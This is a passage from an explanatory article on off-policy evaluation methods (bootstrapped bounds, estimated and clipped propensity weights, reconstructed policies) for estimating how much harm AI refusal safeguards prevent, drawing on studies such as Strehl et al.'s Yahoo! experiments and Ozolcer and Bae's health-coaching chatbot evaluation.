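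The ranges in the table ignore sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it by bootstrapping the range. They resample the rows, recalculate both ends each time, and build an interval from the results. In simulations with 200 cases, their 90% intervals worked about as intended when no case had a very small chance of being observed. When some cases did, the intervals failed as much as 34% of the time in one setting, rather than the intended 10%. Refusal logs contain many such cases, so a company should be cautious about these intervals unless its log is large.

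### Treating changes of policy as random

If a safeguard follows a fixed rule, it gives identical requests the same verdict, so Kireyev's approach can't be used. The method of Strehl and colleagues can still work if the company changed the rule during the logging period. An analyst uses X to estimate how likely the system was to take each action at a randomly chosen moment in that period, then divides by this estimate or by a minimum value τ (tau), whichever is larger.

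This method might apply to Fable 5's biology safeguard, which Anthropic loosened two months after launch. If the system refused every question of some type before the change and answered every one after it, and the log held equal numbers from each period, the estimated probability of refusal would be 0.5. Fifty harms after the change would then suggest that the earlier refusals had prevented another 50.

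For this to work, three things must be true:

- The requests must come from the same distribution throughout the period. If virologists gave up on Fable 5 in June and returned in August, the later questions would be safer than the earlier ones that look the same, and the estimate of prevented harm would be too low.
- The company must not have chosen its rules in response to the outcomes in the log. This fails if it tightened the safeguard because of an attack that the log records.
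- The system must have taken the target policy's action often enough at some point. A request that every version of the rule refused still has no recorded answer.

The first condition can fail quickly. In one of Kireyev's logs, the same version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date to X changed the estimated effect of a refusal by at most 0.13 points. This suggests that the prompts had changed and that the embedding and moderation score captured what mattered for continued use, though they might not capture what matters for harm.

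Strehl and colleagues tested their method on news recommendations at Yahoo!. They started with 64.7 million records of articles that the site had chosen at random, so they could calculate the true click rate of a new policy. They then extracted the records that matched the choices of an algorithm that used no randomness but changed its choices as it learned from earlier clicks. This learning breaks the second condition, but using only the smaller log and estimated probabilities, they still got reasonably accurate results over a wide range of τ.

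In that test, the pool of articles kept changing, so Strehl and colleagues had to split the log into periods with a constant pool and estimate the probabilities separately in each. The same approach wouldn't work for a refusal log with one fixed rule per period.

In a second test, on advertisements, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the estimated click rate from 1.54% to 1.11% for a policy that picked at random from the available adverts. A minimum of τ clips the weights at 1/τ, which biases the estimate downward, as any other clipping does.

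### Reconstructing the policy from features

The most direct substitute for recorded probabilities is a model fitted to the system's past decisions. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, fitted such a model for a chatbot that analysed data from wearable devices. They wanted to know how user ratings and other results would change if the chatbot always used a tool, such as web search, or never did. Seven students rated 280 of the chatbot's replies.

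They fitted one model to predict whether the chatbot would use a tool, and which one, and another to predict whether its reply would be concise or detailed. They multiplied the two predicted probabilities to get the probability of each logged action, and capped the resulting weights at 50. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two decisions are independent given the features. An analyst working with a refusal log would need the same assumption to multiply separate estimates for the classifier's decision and the model's own refusal.

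Unlike many studies of this kind, this study reports how well the reconstructed probabilities were calibrated. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predicted thing happened, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tool use. The error for tool use is large for weighting. If a model predicts a 30% chance of an action whose true chance is 14.3%, the weight is 3.3 when it should be 7.

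Always using tools had the highest estimated value on average, 0.304 on a combined scale, but the 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524. It seemed to do worse than using no tools for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. There were only seven users spread over four such groups, so this result may reflect the reactions of one or two students. Ozolcer and Bae call their findings early and acknowledge that the sample limits statistical conclusions.

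Reporting calibration is good practice, but even perfect calibration wouldn't show that the features are sufficient. In the example log with the flag missing, a score of 0.74 for every request is perfectly calibrated and still gives an estimate of only 394 harms prevented.
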